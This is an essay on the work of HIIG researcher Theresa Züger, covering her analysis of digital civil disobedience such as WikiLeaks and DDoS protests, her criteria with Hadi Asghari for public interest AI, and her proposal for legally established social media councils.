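# Theresa Züger on democratic governance and participation in AI development

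## Who Theresa Züger is and the early work on digital civil disobedience

Theresa Züger is a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, where she works on artificial intelligence and democracy. She argues that anyone who claims to build AI for the public must justify it to that public, shape it with the people it affects, and let outsiders check it. In her view, neither companies nor experts can decide alone what the public interest is.

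Züger studied protest before she worked on AI. After a master's degree in theatre, film and television studies, with German studies and philosophy, in Cologne, she completed a doctorate in media studies at Humboldt University in Berlin in 2017. Her dissertation, *Reload Disobedience*, was about digital civil disobedience. According to HIIG's profile *Theresa Züger, Dr*, she also ran the secretariat of the Third Engagement Report, a German government report on young people's civic engagement in the digital age. She leads the AI & Society Lab, which HIIG launched in 2020, and headed a research group on public interest AI funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. She is now Head of Research for HIIG's work on societal values, transformation and AI. In 2025 she started HIIG's Impact AI project, which develops a way to assess what AI projects do for the common good and sustainability.

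Two ideas from democratic theory, legitimacy and deliberation, recur in this work. Democratic legitimacy means that power is rightful because the people subject to it can take part in it, check it and benefit from it. A government can obey the law and still lack legitimacy, for instance if it hides from voters what it does in their name. Deliberation is public discussion in which people give reasons, listen and may change their views before a decision, whereas an opinion poll only records the views they already hold. Civil disobedience is a hard case for both ideas because someone who breaks a law passed by an elected parliament is defying a decision with a fair claim to legitimacy, and owes other citizens a reason.

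### Defining disobedience and judging it

Züger treats whether an act is civil disobedience and whether it is legitimate as separate questions. She takes her definition from the political philosopher Robin Celikates, with whom she organised workshops on disobedience in Amsterdam, Berlin and Oxford. In *Three Ways to Understanding Civil Disobedience in a Digitized World*, Züger (2015) quotes his definition of civil disobedience as "an intentionally unlawful and principled collective act of protest" with the political aim of changing laws, policies or institutions. This excludes a permitted march, because nobody breaks the law, and an ordinary burglary, because it isn't principled.

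Celikates's definition deliberately omits all the conditions John Rawls set in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which shaped the standard liberal account. For Rawls, the act has to be public and nonviolent, and the protester should show fidelity to law by accepting the penalty. Züger still considers publicity and nonviolence relevant to whether a particular act was justified, which for her depends on how compatible the act is with democracy in its context and how democratically the protesters act.

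Züger takes her standard of legitimacy mainly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote about civil disobedience in 1970. In *Re-thinking civil disobedience*, Züger (2013) reconstructs Arendt's argument that disobedience develops when a significant number of citizens, not necessarily a majority, conclude that the usual ways of opposing their government do not exist or do not work. To be legitimate, they must act in public, unlike criminals, who avoid attention. They must also act together and for the common good, not for private interests. Arendt describes the result as a horizontal alliance between all citizens that respects their plurality.

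The demand for collective action rules out Henry David Thoreau, the American writer whom many people credit with inventing civil disobedience. Thoreau refused to pay taxes in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico, and defended this on grounds of conscience. Arendt objects that conscience concerns only what one person can live with, and that it becomes a political opinion when other people take it up in public. Züger also considers the political situation and the tactics, and holds that no single judgement fits every case.

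### WikiLeaks and the demand for openness

Züger's test case is "Collateral Murder", a video WikiLeaks published in April 2010 that shows US forces killing civilians from the air. WikiLeaks let whistleblowers upload secret material anonymously through an online form. Chelsea Manning was the source of the video.

WikiLeaks fits the aim and principles of civil disobedience fairly easily, since it wanted to change political decisions and appealed to widely shared principles such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It is harder to show that WikiLeaks broke the law. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects a group that publishes secrets of public interest, and Züger wrote in 2013 that nobody had publicly prosecuted WikiLeaks's founder or staff for doing so. Manning, however, did break a duty of secrecy. Züger defines the collective as Manning, the WikiLeaks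 team and the platform, backed by donors who gave 800,000 euros between November 2010 and January 2011.

Züger concludes that the publication was a digital practice of civil disobedience. This holds only if one treats that whole chain as a single actor, because Manning committed the clear breach of law and WikiLeaks made up most of the collective. The donations are also rather weak evidence of broad support, since one cannot tell from a total how many people gave.

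Züger first questions the legitimacy of WikiLeaks. It sought publicity for what it published, but outsiders could see little of how it was organised or how it handled the material. Arendt thought it wholly wrong to accuse people who practise civil disobedience of conspiracy, because they break the law openly. Züger asks whether that still holds for WikiLeaks and whether government secrecy might justify a different standard, but she leaves both questions open. She is firmer in her criticism of Julian Assange, the founder and chief spokesperson, who dominated decisions in a supposedly collective project. On her reading of Arendt, civil disobedience is "not to be a playground for heroes". She thinks movements that oppose opaque governments should themselves meet reasonable criteria of legitimacy.

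The article's criticism of secrecy doesn't distinguish between hiding who sent a file and hiding who selects the files and by what rules. Hiding the sender protects the source, and a whistleblowing platform could hardly work without it. The criticism is stronger when it concerns only the selection, where secrecy is much harder to excuse.

The philosopher Candice Delmas (2018) argues in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* that a leak of government secrets can be justified if it exposes serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to debate, if the leaker takes care to limit the harm, and if the leaker has tried lawful channels first. In her view, Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance meet these conditions, but WikiLeaks's unedited release of emails from the US Democratic Party does not. The conditions do not address who inside an organisation makes the decision,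 which is what bothered Züger about Assange.

### Friction and the types of digital action

Züger then widened the inquiry from one organisation to digital protest in general, working with the media scholar Stefania Milan and the political scientist Leonie Tanczer. The central term of *Sand in the Information Society Machine* (Züger, Milan and Tanczer, 2015) is friction, which comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing and is a metaphor for the diverse and sometimes conflicting entanglements that produce new arrangements of culture and power. Friction can help to build up a dominant power as well as wear one down, so it differs from resistance. Züger and colleagues look for it where activists meet a technology that changes their tactics, and where the changed tactics no longer fit the theory of civil disobedience.

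On 21 December 1995, thousands of people joined an Italian protest against French nuclear tests by repeatedly reloading ten websites until they became temporarily unavailable. Its promoters described it as a networked version of a peaceful sit-in. In 1998 the Electronic Disturbance Theatre, a group that supported the Zapatista movement in Mexico, launched FloodNet, a small program that did the reloading automatically. Both are early examples of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) action, in which many computers overload a site with requests. Anyone can see a person blocking a doorway, but as Züger pointed out in 2013, someone who finds a web page down may never learn that a protest caused it. The protesters therefore have to explain themselves through other channels, often after the event.

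Governments may also interpret an action differently from how the activists intend it. A member of the Electronic Disturbance Theatre recalled that governments reacted as if to a bomb, although the first FloodNet actions were not illegal at the time. Züger and colleagues base these observations on selected cases and present the article as a contribution to theory, not as an empirical generalisation.

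Züger had sketched a typology of tactics in *Disobey 2.0* (2014), an HIIG blog post on the doctoral project. Semiotic disobedience manipulates signs, images or code, as when somebody defaces a website. Narrative disobedience stages a fiction. The activist groups the Yes Men and the Peng! Collective, for example, have built websites that present an invented reality. DDoS actions are architectural because they use the structure of the internet to protest. Whistleblowing is "epistemic", a term Züger takes from the political theorist Manohar Kumar, because it exposes wrongs that were kept secret from citizens.

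In *Coding resistance* (2021), a chapter for *The Cambridge Companion to Civil Disobedience*, Züger points out that cases of digital civil disobedience vary in how much they depend on technology and in how humans and machines interact in them. She also suspects that the label "digital" may soon seem unnecessary, since so much human activity depends on technology without anyone noticing. For now, she writes, the word marks an action as less familiar, less valid or even less real.

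One example of digital civil disobedience is the hack of Bildschirmtext, an interactive text service of the West German post office through which customers could make payments. Wau Holland and Steffen Wernery, two founders of the hacker group Chaos Computer Club, found it insecure. In 1984 according to Züger, or 1985 according to the joint article, they transferred 135,000 Deutschmarks from a Hamburg bank's account to the club's. A day later they returned the money at a press conference, and they explained on television why they had taken it.

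The transfer meets Celikates's definition because it was deliberate and unlawful, and the club acted collectively to make a public institution protect its customers' data. It also largely fits Arendt's account. Although the hackers gave no warning, they admitted what they had done immediately, kept nothing and gave the public an issue to debate. The protest depended very heavily on technology, since nobody could have demonstrated the flaw through a street protest.

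Züger argues from digital cases that the "civil" in civil disobedience should no longer refer to citizenship of a state but to membership of civil society, whatever a person's nationality, because protesters now gather across borders and confront companies as well as governments. *A reply to Theresa Züger* (2014), published on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, found her use of political philosophy compelling but observed that all her cases involved the internet, where clear and well-functioning legal regimes are particularly hard to find. Such cases cannot settle whether disobedience in general is no longer tied to the state.

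### Anonymous and automated protest

The sharpest disputes concern Anonymous, a loose online collective that ran DDoS attacks on PayPal and other companies that had blocked donations to WikiLeaks. The writer Evgeny Morozov was sympathetic to such attacks as a form of dissent and thought Anonymous's attacks met all but one of Rawls's criteria. The participants hid their identities and so did not accept the legal consequences. Züger reports that Morozov therefore did not consider the attacks civil disobedience.

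Züger and colleagues answer by citing Arendt, who distrusted self-sacrifice as proof of serious concern because fanatics sacrifice themselves too. They argue that when penalties are unjust or grossly disproportionate, anonymity may be the only way to protest and stay protected. Züger's own example of excessive punishment is Aaron Swartz, who faced 35 years in prison for downloading four million research articles. But other citizens cannot hold an anonymous actor to account, and anyone can claim to speak for the group Anonymous. They conclude that in many cases anonymity does not make an act less justified, but does make the people behind it harder to trust.

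The answer is less settled for automation. Critics say that ready-made tools invite impulsive clicks and that the human protester starts to disappear behind the software. Züger and colleagues reply that no outsider can measure intention objectively, and that an act the law treats as a felony is hardly a trivial gesture. This reply addresses the charge of frivolity better than the concern about the protester disappearing. They also concede that constant use of one tool can make a protest lose its particular message. In a 2015 talk, Züger still places DDoS actions in a grey area, for reasons she says differ from Morozov's.

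Delmas supports this point with the example of botnets, networks of computers under remote control. Comparing a botnet to a sit-in makes some sense if people volunteer their machines, but Anonymous has also used "zombie" botnets, which it assembled by infecting other people's computers with malware. Delmas argues against Celikates that a definition broad enough to include these stretches civil disobedience beyond recognition, and adds that many members of Anonymous never wanted to be civil. Delmas would classify most digital lawbreaking as something else, such as vigilantism or whistleblowing, and only a small remainder as civil disobedience.

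Züger had defended the wider use of the term three years before Delmas wrote. She argued that "hacktivism" and "whistleblowing" do not always imply a breach of law, and that neither word is tied to the long tradition of democratic thought that helps people evaluate such a breach. She even sees the dispute over the definition as an advantage, because it keeps public debate going. Her argument supports the concept better than it supports any particular botnet attack. An attack that takes over strangers' computers gives those people no say, so by Arendt's standard of plurality it would seem to be illegitimate even if it met the definition.

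### The 2025 workshop on AI resistance

Züger returned to the subject of dissent, this time against AI, at a workshop in Berlin on 21 July 2025 that she organised with Can Şimşek, a lawyer who was then a fellow at HIIG. The programme in HIIG's *From Rejection to Regulation* (2025) lists Şimşek and the legal scholar Ayşe Gizem Yaşar as presenting their report on resistance to AI, with Züger as commentator. Şimşek and Yaşar use "resistance" broadly, to cover public protests, legal challenges, critical scholarship and grassroots advocacy. They also count some regulation, such as the bans on certain uses of AI in the EU's AI Act, as resistance that states have made official.

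*AI resistance* (2025), HIIG's article on the report, gives examples that include a poisoned dataset, street protests against data centres and the 148-day writers' strike that stopped Hollywood. A lawful strike or march is not civil disobedience in Celikates's sense, so the workshop covered a much wider subject than the dissertation. HIIG lists the disobedience research and the AI research among Züger's projects without deriving one from the other. The AI theory, which she wrote with her HIIG colleague Hadi Asghari, starts instead from the theory of the public interest.

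## Why AI for the public interest needs public deliberation

Political theorists and lawyers have argued for centuries about what the public interest is and who may decide it. Züger and Asghari use that debate to work out when an AI system is socially good. By 2022, when they published their theory of public interest AI, companies, governments and researchers had written many ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines largely shared principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but gave much less detail on how to put them into practice and who should oversee this. Züger and Asghari therefore shift attention from the values to how people decide what an AI system should do.

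They argue that anyone who claims to serve the public interest owes the public a justification. What serves the public depends on the case and changes over time, so a fixed list of values can't settle it. The people concerned have to work it out through deliberation, within limits set by equality and human rights. They conclude that whoever builds AI in the public interest must make this deliberation part of the development.

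### The theory behind the argument

The demand for justification comes from the philosopher Virginia Held, who wrote about the public interest in 1970. She considered whether a formula could define it, such as what most people want or what they all have in common, and concluded that people have to judge each case separately. For Held, an interest is more than a want because it includes a claim that one can justify it to others. Different groups make rival claims, so a society needs some way to decide between them. Talk of the public interest therefore presupposes a political system, however primitive.

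Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, defines the public interest as the outcomes that best serve the long-run survival and well-being of a collective understood as a public. He adds that these outcomes can shift as conditions change, even within one case. Bozeman combines this ideal with a fair procedure for getting closer to it, which he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey.

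Dewey wanted citizens to investigate public problems as scientists ideally would, by arguing openly and accepting that their own views might be wrong. Citizens may change what they want after hearing how a problem affects others, which Bozeman calls social learning. Dewey knew that propaganda, secrecy and economic power could mislead a public, but he trusted democracies to correct their mistakes as long as debate stayed open-minded and transparent.

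The limit on what deliberation may decide comes from the legal scholar Mike Feintuck. He traced the term "public interest" through several centuries of British and American law and found that its uses vary a lot. Seventeenth-century English lawyers associated it with protecting private property from Crown and Parliament, while the US communications regulator later used it against dominant economic interests. Feintuck concludes that the concept's core purpose is equality of citizenship and that it should counterbalance the power of dominant groups. Because AI can also affect people who are not citizens of the country concerned, Züger and Asghari extend this equality to all humans, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

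### What the criteria demand of a project

Züger and Asghari derive five criteria from this theory. The people who start a project must first give a public justification, explaining to fellow citizens how the system would help solve a given problem and why it is better than the alternatives. Their reasons must rest on something the public already shares, such as a constitution, a law or an agreed goal. Nobody can fully answer these questions in advance, so a best effort is enough to start. Some projects should end here, because many tasks have no public justification for automation.

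The criterion of equality goes further than the usual tests for bias. Züger and Asghari imagine that Facebook claimed to act in the public interest. If its newsfeed showed misinformation and manipulative advertisements to all groups equally, it would be technically unbiased, but it would not make users, advertisers and the platform any more equal. Developers must therefore ask how a system shifts power and whether it should exist. They should also make it accessible to everyone and, as far as possible, open source.

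Deliberation and co-design (designing a system together with its users and the people it affects) can take many forms. Züger and Asghari mention town hall meetings, surveys, interviews and online documentation. Whatever the form, people must be able to raise the issues they consider important and have a direct way to contact the project.

Technical safeguards cover accuracy, privacy and security. They support the other criteria because an inaccurate system loses the benefit that justified it, and people without privacy cannot lead the independent lives that free deliberation requires.

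Openness to validation means that outsiders can check whether a system does what the project promised in its public justification. A company that publishes a lot of code still fails this test if nobody can use the code to make that check. If privacy or intellectual property prevents a project from publishing its code or data, the project has to explain why and offer another way to check the system. Citizens also need direct access to the people who can change the system or shut it down.

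In 2022 Züger and Asghari treated environmental harm as a matter of equality between generations. In *Introduction to the special issue on AI systems for the public interest*, Züger and Asghari (2024) make sustainability a sixth criterion because it is closely connected to long-term human survival and well-being, the two concerns of Bozeman's definition. This change was already public in December 2022, when HIIG's press release *When does an AI serve the public interest?* listed six conditions.

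### Who belongs to the public

The people running an AI project need to know who its public is before they can deliberate with it. Dewey thought of a public as the people indirectly but seriously affected by something, for good or ill. In the public of an AI system, Züger and Asghari include its direct users, the people whose data trained it, and everyone affected by decisions based on it. They also take into account indirect effects on society as a whole.

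Their example is a system that analyses and predicts traffic flows to help a city plan its streets. The professional users are city planners, public officials and architects, and a developer who consulted only them might build something that suits their work well. But the plans may reshape the city and put some groups of road users at a lasting disadvantage, so these groups need a say in the design. By the same reasoning, the public includes the people whose journeys supplied the data, even if they never see the software.

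The example also shows that developers have to revise their list of who loses out as the work goes on, because who loses out depends on a plan that does not exist yet when the consultation starts. Keeping the list current is harder still for general-purpose AI. The Australian legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public for such a model keeps shifting and growing as new uses and effects appear.

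### Whether developers are excluded by definition

The theory's central claim is that no team of developers, however skilled, ethical or diverse, can determine what is in the public interest. Züger and Asghari call this "simply true by definition".

The claim that AI for the public interest needs public deliberation does not follow from Bozeman's definition of the public interest, which mentions only outcomes. Suppose engineers consult nobody and write software that finds leaks in a city's water pipes. If it saves water and harms no one, it may well serve the city's long-run well-being, and the engineers will have judged the public interest correctly without public deliberation. The claim follows only if a fair public procedure is part of what makes something the public interest.

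Züger and Asghari have a premise of roughly this kind. Bozeman, following Dewey, thinks that deliberation partly reveals the ideal of the public interest. But deliberation can reveal something that was already there, and somebody else might find it another way. Dewey also admits that a public can be mistaken, and citizens can only be wrong about the public interest if it is more than whatever they conclude. So procedure can be at most one part of the definition of the public interest. Held's argument also doesn't show that every project needs its own deliberation, since parliaments and courts also decide between rival claims.

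The claim is more convincing if "determine" means to settle a question with authority. The engineers have no mandate to decide for everyone else, even if they guess the public interest correctly. Züger and Asghari also give a practical reason. Developers who don't ask people about their interests have to assume them, which can lead to misunderstandings, a lack of acceptance or the complete failure of a project. This argument doesn't depend on how "determine" is defined, and evidence could support or refute it. But it shows only that developers should usually consult the public, which is a weaker claim than the one Züger and Asghari make.

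Open deliberation can also produce bad results, which is a problem for a procedural definition of the public interest. Suppose residents debate the traffic plan openly, and most of them agree to speed up commuter traffic by cutting the bus lines to a poor district. Dewey could hardly fault the procedure, but the plan violates equality. It is not in the public interest on Züger and Asghari's theory, because they require AI at least not to undermine equality and human rights. Feintuck also refuses to reduce the public interest to procedure, and Held rules out policies that conflict with a society's minimal values.

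So equality overrides deliberation, much as constitutional rights restrict a majority in parliament. That works when the violation is clear, but less well when people disagree about what equality requires. A congestion charge, for instance, takes a larger share of a poor driver's income than a rich driver's, but may speed up the buses that many poor people use. Residents would then have to deliberate about what equality means, even though equality is supposed to limit their deliberation. Züger and Asghari do not name a body that would make the final decision, but their emphasis on the rule of law makes courts the obvious candidate.

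### Vagueness and participation washing

Critics since at least the political scientist Arthur Bentley in 1908 have objected that the public interest is too vague to be a useful concept. Züger and Asghari respond by citing Richard Flathman, who argued in 1966 that ambiguity is a weak reason to discard a political concept. They add that a certain openness lets each society and generation redefine the term, and that nobody gives up on justice or democracy because they are hard to measure. I think this justifies keeping the concept, but not every use of it. Züger and Asghari observe that many developers rely on a "gut feeling" that they are contributing to society, and that some cite the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to give no criteria at all. The vagueness is tolerable only if the developers of each project say what they mean by the public interest and let others dispute it.

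Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of participation washing, in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to hide that participants have no influence. Züger and Asghari accept the warning and reply that a project should treat participants as experts in their own field, stay in regular contact with them and design with them instead of for them. These are good practices, but an organisation could follow them all and still ignore what the participants recommend.

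In *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects*, Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson (2025) reviewed 27 projects from the research literature, most of them on health or the environment, and distinguished participation in labour from participation in decisions. People from outside helped to acquire the data in 21 projects, but explicitly took part in the planning in only five. In a project that counts police killings in the United States, for example, members of the public submit data while one journalist runs everything. In a health data cooperative, the participants decide who gets access to the data. Collecting data for somebody else's project becomes participation washing when the organisers present it as a say in decisions, so Fassbender and colleagues recommend that projects state clearly what kind of participation they offer.

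### From deliberation to a working system

Even sincere participation may not produce usable software. Züger and Asghari concede that "design by committee" often goes badly with creative work, and that translating what citizens say into technical decisions is difficult. They leave this problem to further research.

Judith Faßbender, a doctoral researcher in Züger's group, has tried to narrow it with design patterns. The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who in the 1970s collected recurring problems in building and planning, each with the core of a solution that others could adapt. *Particles of a Whole* (Fassbender, 2021) sketches two patterns for AI. One comes from work on Wheelmap, a map of wheelchair-accessible places. Software was to recognise barriers and aids in photographs, and somebody had to choose which features to label in the training images. In Faßbender's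 pattern, representatives of the users choose the labels in a workshop before annotation starts. Their decision goes directly into the training data, so nobody has to translate a general wish into code.

The other pattern concerns software that translates German into simpler German. A simplified sentence can be grammatically correct but have the wrong meaning, and readers who depend on the simple version may be unable to check it against the original. Fassbender therefore suggests checking the output at several levels, with advocacy organisations, public bodies and citizens. The doctoral project aims to produce a catalogue of patterns, including some for shared decisions on who may access and use data, according to HIIG's *Public Interest AI*, the project's website. HIIG's *Judith Faßbender* still describes the doctorate as under way. The two sketches make the approach plausible but do not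 show that it works across many kinds of system.

Deliberation about finished tools seems easier to organise. Nesta's *Public AI assurance* describes a British pilot in 2025 in which 281 members of the public and users of social care discussed two AI tools in 36 workshops. One analyses responses to government consultations and the other reduces paperwork for social workers. The process produced a label for each tool that summarised public confidence in it. But the participants were judging software that others had built, which is a weaker form of participation than co-design.

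Cost is also a problem, even for Züger's own group, which developed Simba, a free tool that simplifies German texts online. In HIIG's *From theory to practice and back again* (2024), Freya Hewett reports that the team consulted experts, including researchers with experience of disability and discrimination, and asked users for feedback. A more participatory process would have been difficult because of the cost and the intricacies of design. Hewett still considers justification, safeguards and openness to validation important for projects of any size, but thinks expectations about participation should depend on a project's scale.

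Requiring less deliberation for small projects is reasonable if deliberation is mainly a way to avoid mistakes, because a small tool can do less damage than a national welfare system. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers, by definition, cannot determine the public interest, because that claim would apply whatever a project's budget.

### The case for experts

In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) argues for combining expertise with participation, but first sets out the case for leaving AI governance to experts. Supporters of expert governance argue that scientists establish what is true by evidence and method, whereas democracy gives everyone an equal voice, including people who know nothing about the subject. They add that exaggerated fears and unrealistic hopes distort public debate about AI, and that the technology moves faster than democratic procedures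 when some decisions cannot wait. On this view, governments were right to put epidemiological expertise ahead of public opinion when they imposed lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The argument from truth holds for factual questions. Residents can't decide by discussion whether a traffic model predicts congestion accurately, and the criterion of technical safeguards gives specialists a large role. But technical expertise can't settle whether a shorter commute is worth a noisier street. Similarly, in the lockdown example, an epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but not how much lost schooling that is worth.

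Ter-Minassian gives an encouraging example of lay people handling technical material. In 2019 France drew 150 citizens by lot to propose climate measures. With expert support, they produced 149 proposals in seven sessions over several months. Some of the citizens felt, though, that the experts were steering the discussion. The government later weakened several of the proposals, and the citizens had no power to stop it. The objection about speed also remains, since an AI company can release a new model in the time such an assembly takes.

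### The power to contest a decision

Cohen and Suzor regard this lack of power as a general weakness of deliberation. They are mainly concerned about AI companies that invite the public to take part. In 2023, for example, Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude. In such exercises, the company usually chooses the questions and decides whether the answers are feasible. A consensus may also hide the fact that some people were left out or that nobody could raise the most contentious issue. Cohen and Suzor therefore want the public to be able to challenge decisions from outside, and name three conditions for this.

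People need ways to organise, because most complaint procedures only handle individual cases. Power has to be divided, so that auditors or ethics boards can object without the company dismissing them. A formal division is not always enough. OpenAI's non-profit board removed the chief executive Sam Altman in late 2023, but investors and staff soon forced his return. The public also needs information that the company does not control, such as from independent audits, public reports of incidents or legal rights of access. Australia's unlawful "robodebt" scheme, which automated the recovery of supposed welfare debts, shows why several routes are useful. It took complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, lawsuits and official inquiries to expose the scheme.

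Züger and Asghari's framework meets these demands in part. Openness to validation covers the demand for independent information, and Cohen and Suzor cite Züger and Asghari on this point. Züger and Asghari also say that AI development must allow contestation. But their 2022 framework gives citizens a channel to the people in charge, who may listen and do nothing. Cohen and Suzor's proposals would add outside pressure and, in some cases, a right to take legal action. These proposals strengthen the case for deliberation, because an organisation has more reason to take participants seriously if they can challenge its decisions afterwards.

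### Commercial AI and the duty of states

Companies can also adopt the phrase "public interest AI" without the process behind it. The political scientist Ulrike Klinger and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker discuss this risk in *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024). Klinger thinks calling AI "good" is an important part of marketing it, and she sees hardly any incentive for profit-seeking companies to build AI for the public interest. Hacker thinks many such projects are worthwhile but considers the danger of "ethics washing" quite serious. Public interest AI was also one of the themes of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Birhane, in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, the summit overlooked the concentration of markets and corporate power.

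Züger and Asghari guard against this by excluding all projects whose main aim is profit, even if they do no harm, benefit society and follow every ethical guideline. An excellent cancer test that a company sold mainly to make money would not count as public interest AI. Some economists object that profitability itself contributes to the public interest. Züger and Asghari point to monopoly prices and pollution, but these examples show only that private gain and public benefit can conflict. They argue more convincingly that a developer who has to maximise profit has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to ignore participants whose wishes would cost money. They suggest non-profit companies and commons, which are resources that a community runs together, as other ways to pay for a system.

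This strict rule leaves most AI outside the framework. For commercial systems, Züger and Asghari rely on regulation, supplemented by ethics rules that they want to make binding. Public interest AI and commercial AI also overlap. Simba is based on Meta's language model Llama 3, whose training data has little documentation, as HIIG acknowledges. In the 2023 HIIG blog post *Public Interest AI*, Züger wrote that the group wanted to make public interest AI a real alternative to purely commercial projects within five years. Money is an obvious obstacle. Hacker compared a German technology and climate fund of one billion euros, to last until 2030, with the 37 billion that Meta planned to spend on AI in 2024 alone.

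Züger has since spoken more directly about the AI industry, telling Jungblut (2025), in *Public Interest AI*, that central parts of it are in "very problematic hands" that do not have the common good in mind at all. She cited Elon Musk's chatbot Grok as an example of a system meant to influence society politically. She called on states to take the lead by limiting AI where it makes harmful social developments worse, promoting an ecosystem of AI for the common good, and scrutinising AI's social side effects, which researchers do not yet understand well enough.

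This goes beyond the criteria for individual projects, but it fits the theory. A democratic state has a mandate that a company lacks, and it can impose rules on developers who would not volunteer for deliberation. It must still meet the same standards when it uses AI itself. The Dutch government failed to do so with SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud that a court stopped in 2020.

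## How citizens could oversee platforms through social media councils

Züger and Asghari's criteria for public interest AI exclude companies that mainly seek profit, which leaves the state to regulate them. Züger has also considered how citizens could directly help oversee such companies, in work with Clara Iglesias Keller of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. In *Promises and perils of democratic legitimacy in Social Media Councils*, Iglesias Keller and Züger (2023) propose a council that could question and veto social media platforms' decisions. This is the most concrete institutional design in Züger's work, but it concerns platforms such as Facebook, not companies that develop AI.

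A social media council is a body outside a platform's ordinary management that reviews or advises on its rules and decisions. Platforms decide what people may publish and see, yet no democratic process binds them. Iglesias Keller and Züger ask how far a council could make up for this lack of democratic control. Their essay appeared in Kettemann and Schulz's collection *Platform://Democracy* (2023), for which more than 30 researchers examined such councils.

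### Three kinds of legitimacy

The standard they use for democratic legitimacy comes from research on the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input and output legitimacy in 1999, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in 2013. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, output legitimacy from results that serve them, and throughput legitimacy from the quality of the process, including its transparency, accountability and openness to outside groups. Haggart and Iglesias Keller (2021) applied all three to online platforms in *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*.

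Suppose a platform deletes a post under its hate speech rule. The rule has input legitimacy if the people it affects had some power over it. The deletion has throughput legitimacy if the post's author is told the reasons and gets a fair appeal. Output legitimacy depends on whether the rule reduces abuse without silencing ordinary debate.

Schmidt thinks that input and output can partly compensate for each other. People may accept a decision they dislike, for example, if they know it was reached democratically. Good throughput adds little to either kind of legitimacy, because voters expect a smooth procedure and rarely give a government credit for it. But they judge a government harshly when the procedure fails, which damages both its input and output legitimacy.

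Procedure also cannot replace participation because an appeals body may be perfectly fair and still apply rules that the company alone wrote. Voters don't have to elect every decision-maker, though. In many democracies judges are unelected, but elected politicians set up the courts and can reform them. In the conference version of their paper, Haggart and Iglesias Keller conclude that a platform has input legitimacy only if the citizens it affects have the power to alter it.

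Schmidt's point about what voters reward is harder to apply to platforms. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Evelyn Douek finds that the appeals body Meta created has gained considerable institutional legitimacy, although it avoids the most controversial questions. So a company can apparently win acceptance through procedure. But people can accept a process without participating in it, and the point about who writes the rules holds however they feel about the appeals.

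### Internal and external councils

Iglesias Keller and Züger call a council internal if a platform creates it on its own terms. Their main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews selected decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations.

Facebook's Oversight Board publishes its decisions with reasons and consults outside groups, so its throughput legitimacy is fairly strong. Its input legitimacy is weak. Before its launch, when Facebook had about 2.5 billion users, 650 people from 88 countries attended workshops and 1,206 answered an online questionnaire. Even these people had no say over the Community Standards, the company rules the Board applies.

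Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, also doubts the Board's independence. Meta provides all its money and appoints the trustees, who choose the members, set their pay and can remove them. The Board has no power over advertising, platform design or the recommendation algorithm. It also decides very few cases. In the second quarter of 2022, it received 347,304 and resolved three, according to Aleksandra Kuczerawy's essay in Kettemann and Schulz's collection.

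The Board has nevertheless won some concessions. Meta agreed to tell users when it removes a post at a government's informal request, which campaigners had demanded for years without success. But Chu reports that by May 2023, only 75 of the Board's 266 recommendations showed any sign of implementation. This supports Iglesias Keller and Züger's view that a second round of review does little to change who holds power.

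Their other internal example is Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, a group of civil society organisations that advised the company on its products and rules. Elon Musk dissolved it after he took over Twitter in 2022, which shows that a council cannot protect anyone from an owner who can abolish it. Züger had objected to a similar concentration of power in one man when she wrote about WikiLeaks.

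Article 19, an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, has proposed an external council that would serve several platforms. Its members would come from different parts of society and judge content moderation by international human rights standards. Companies would join voluntarily and promise to follow its decisions. No single owner could close the council, and local members would understand the language and politics of their country. But a company could refuse to join, so Iglesias Keller and Züger still regard the model as self-regulation.

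### Digital citizens

A council meant to represent the people needs a definition of who they are. Iglesias Keller and Züger consider it too narrow to count only the platform's users, because platforms also affect people who never signed up, for example by collecting data about them or by changing how their society debates politics. Using a platform also doesn't give anyone legitimate power over it, since clicking on a post is not a vote on the platform's rules.

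Iglesias Keller and Züger propose the term "digital citizen" instead. They use it in a political sense, taken from Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert and from Akwugo Emejulu and Callum McGregor. On this view, people become digital citizens by claiming rights and a share in decisions from technology companies as well as states, and anyone living in a digitised world can make such claims. Some other researchers use the term for a person who can find and judge information online, and others for one who behaves responsibly there.

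Schmidt holds that people who govern themselves need a shared identity or a common political will. Iglesias Keller and Züger admit that digital citizens do not fully have either yet, and describe them as a public that is still forming. The idea of digital citizens is therefore more useful for deciding whom a council should listen to than for deciding who should elect it. A hate campaign on a platform may target a refugee who has no vote in the country concerned. Iglesias Keller and Züger don't settle whether such a person could help elect the council.

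### The proposed council

Iglesias Keller and Züger want a law to establish the council and set out its structure. Because an elected parliament would pass the law, the council would gain some legitimacy from the popular vote, and a platform could not dissolve it. The council would be national so that it could respond to local problems, and they leave international structures aside. Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, instead proposes several layers of councils that could make rules as well as judge cases.

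The government would nominate the national council's political representatives and parliament would approve them, as happens with many independent regulators. Citizens would elect other members, who could be users or non-users of the platform. Local advocates for vulnerable groups would also have seats, and academics, journalists or activists could join as guests on particular issues. Before the council starts, public events would help identify groups that should take part.

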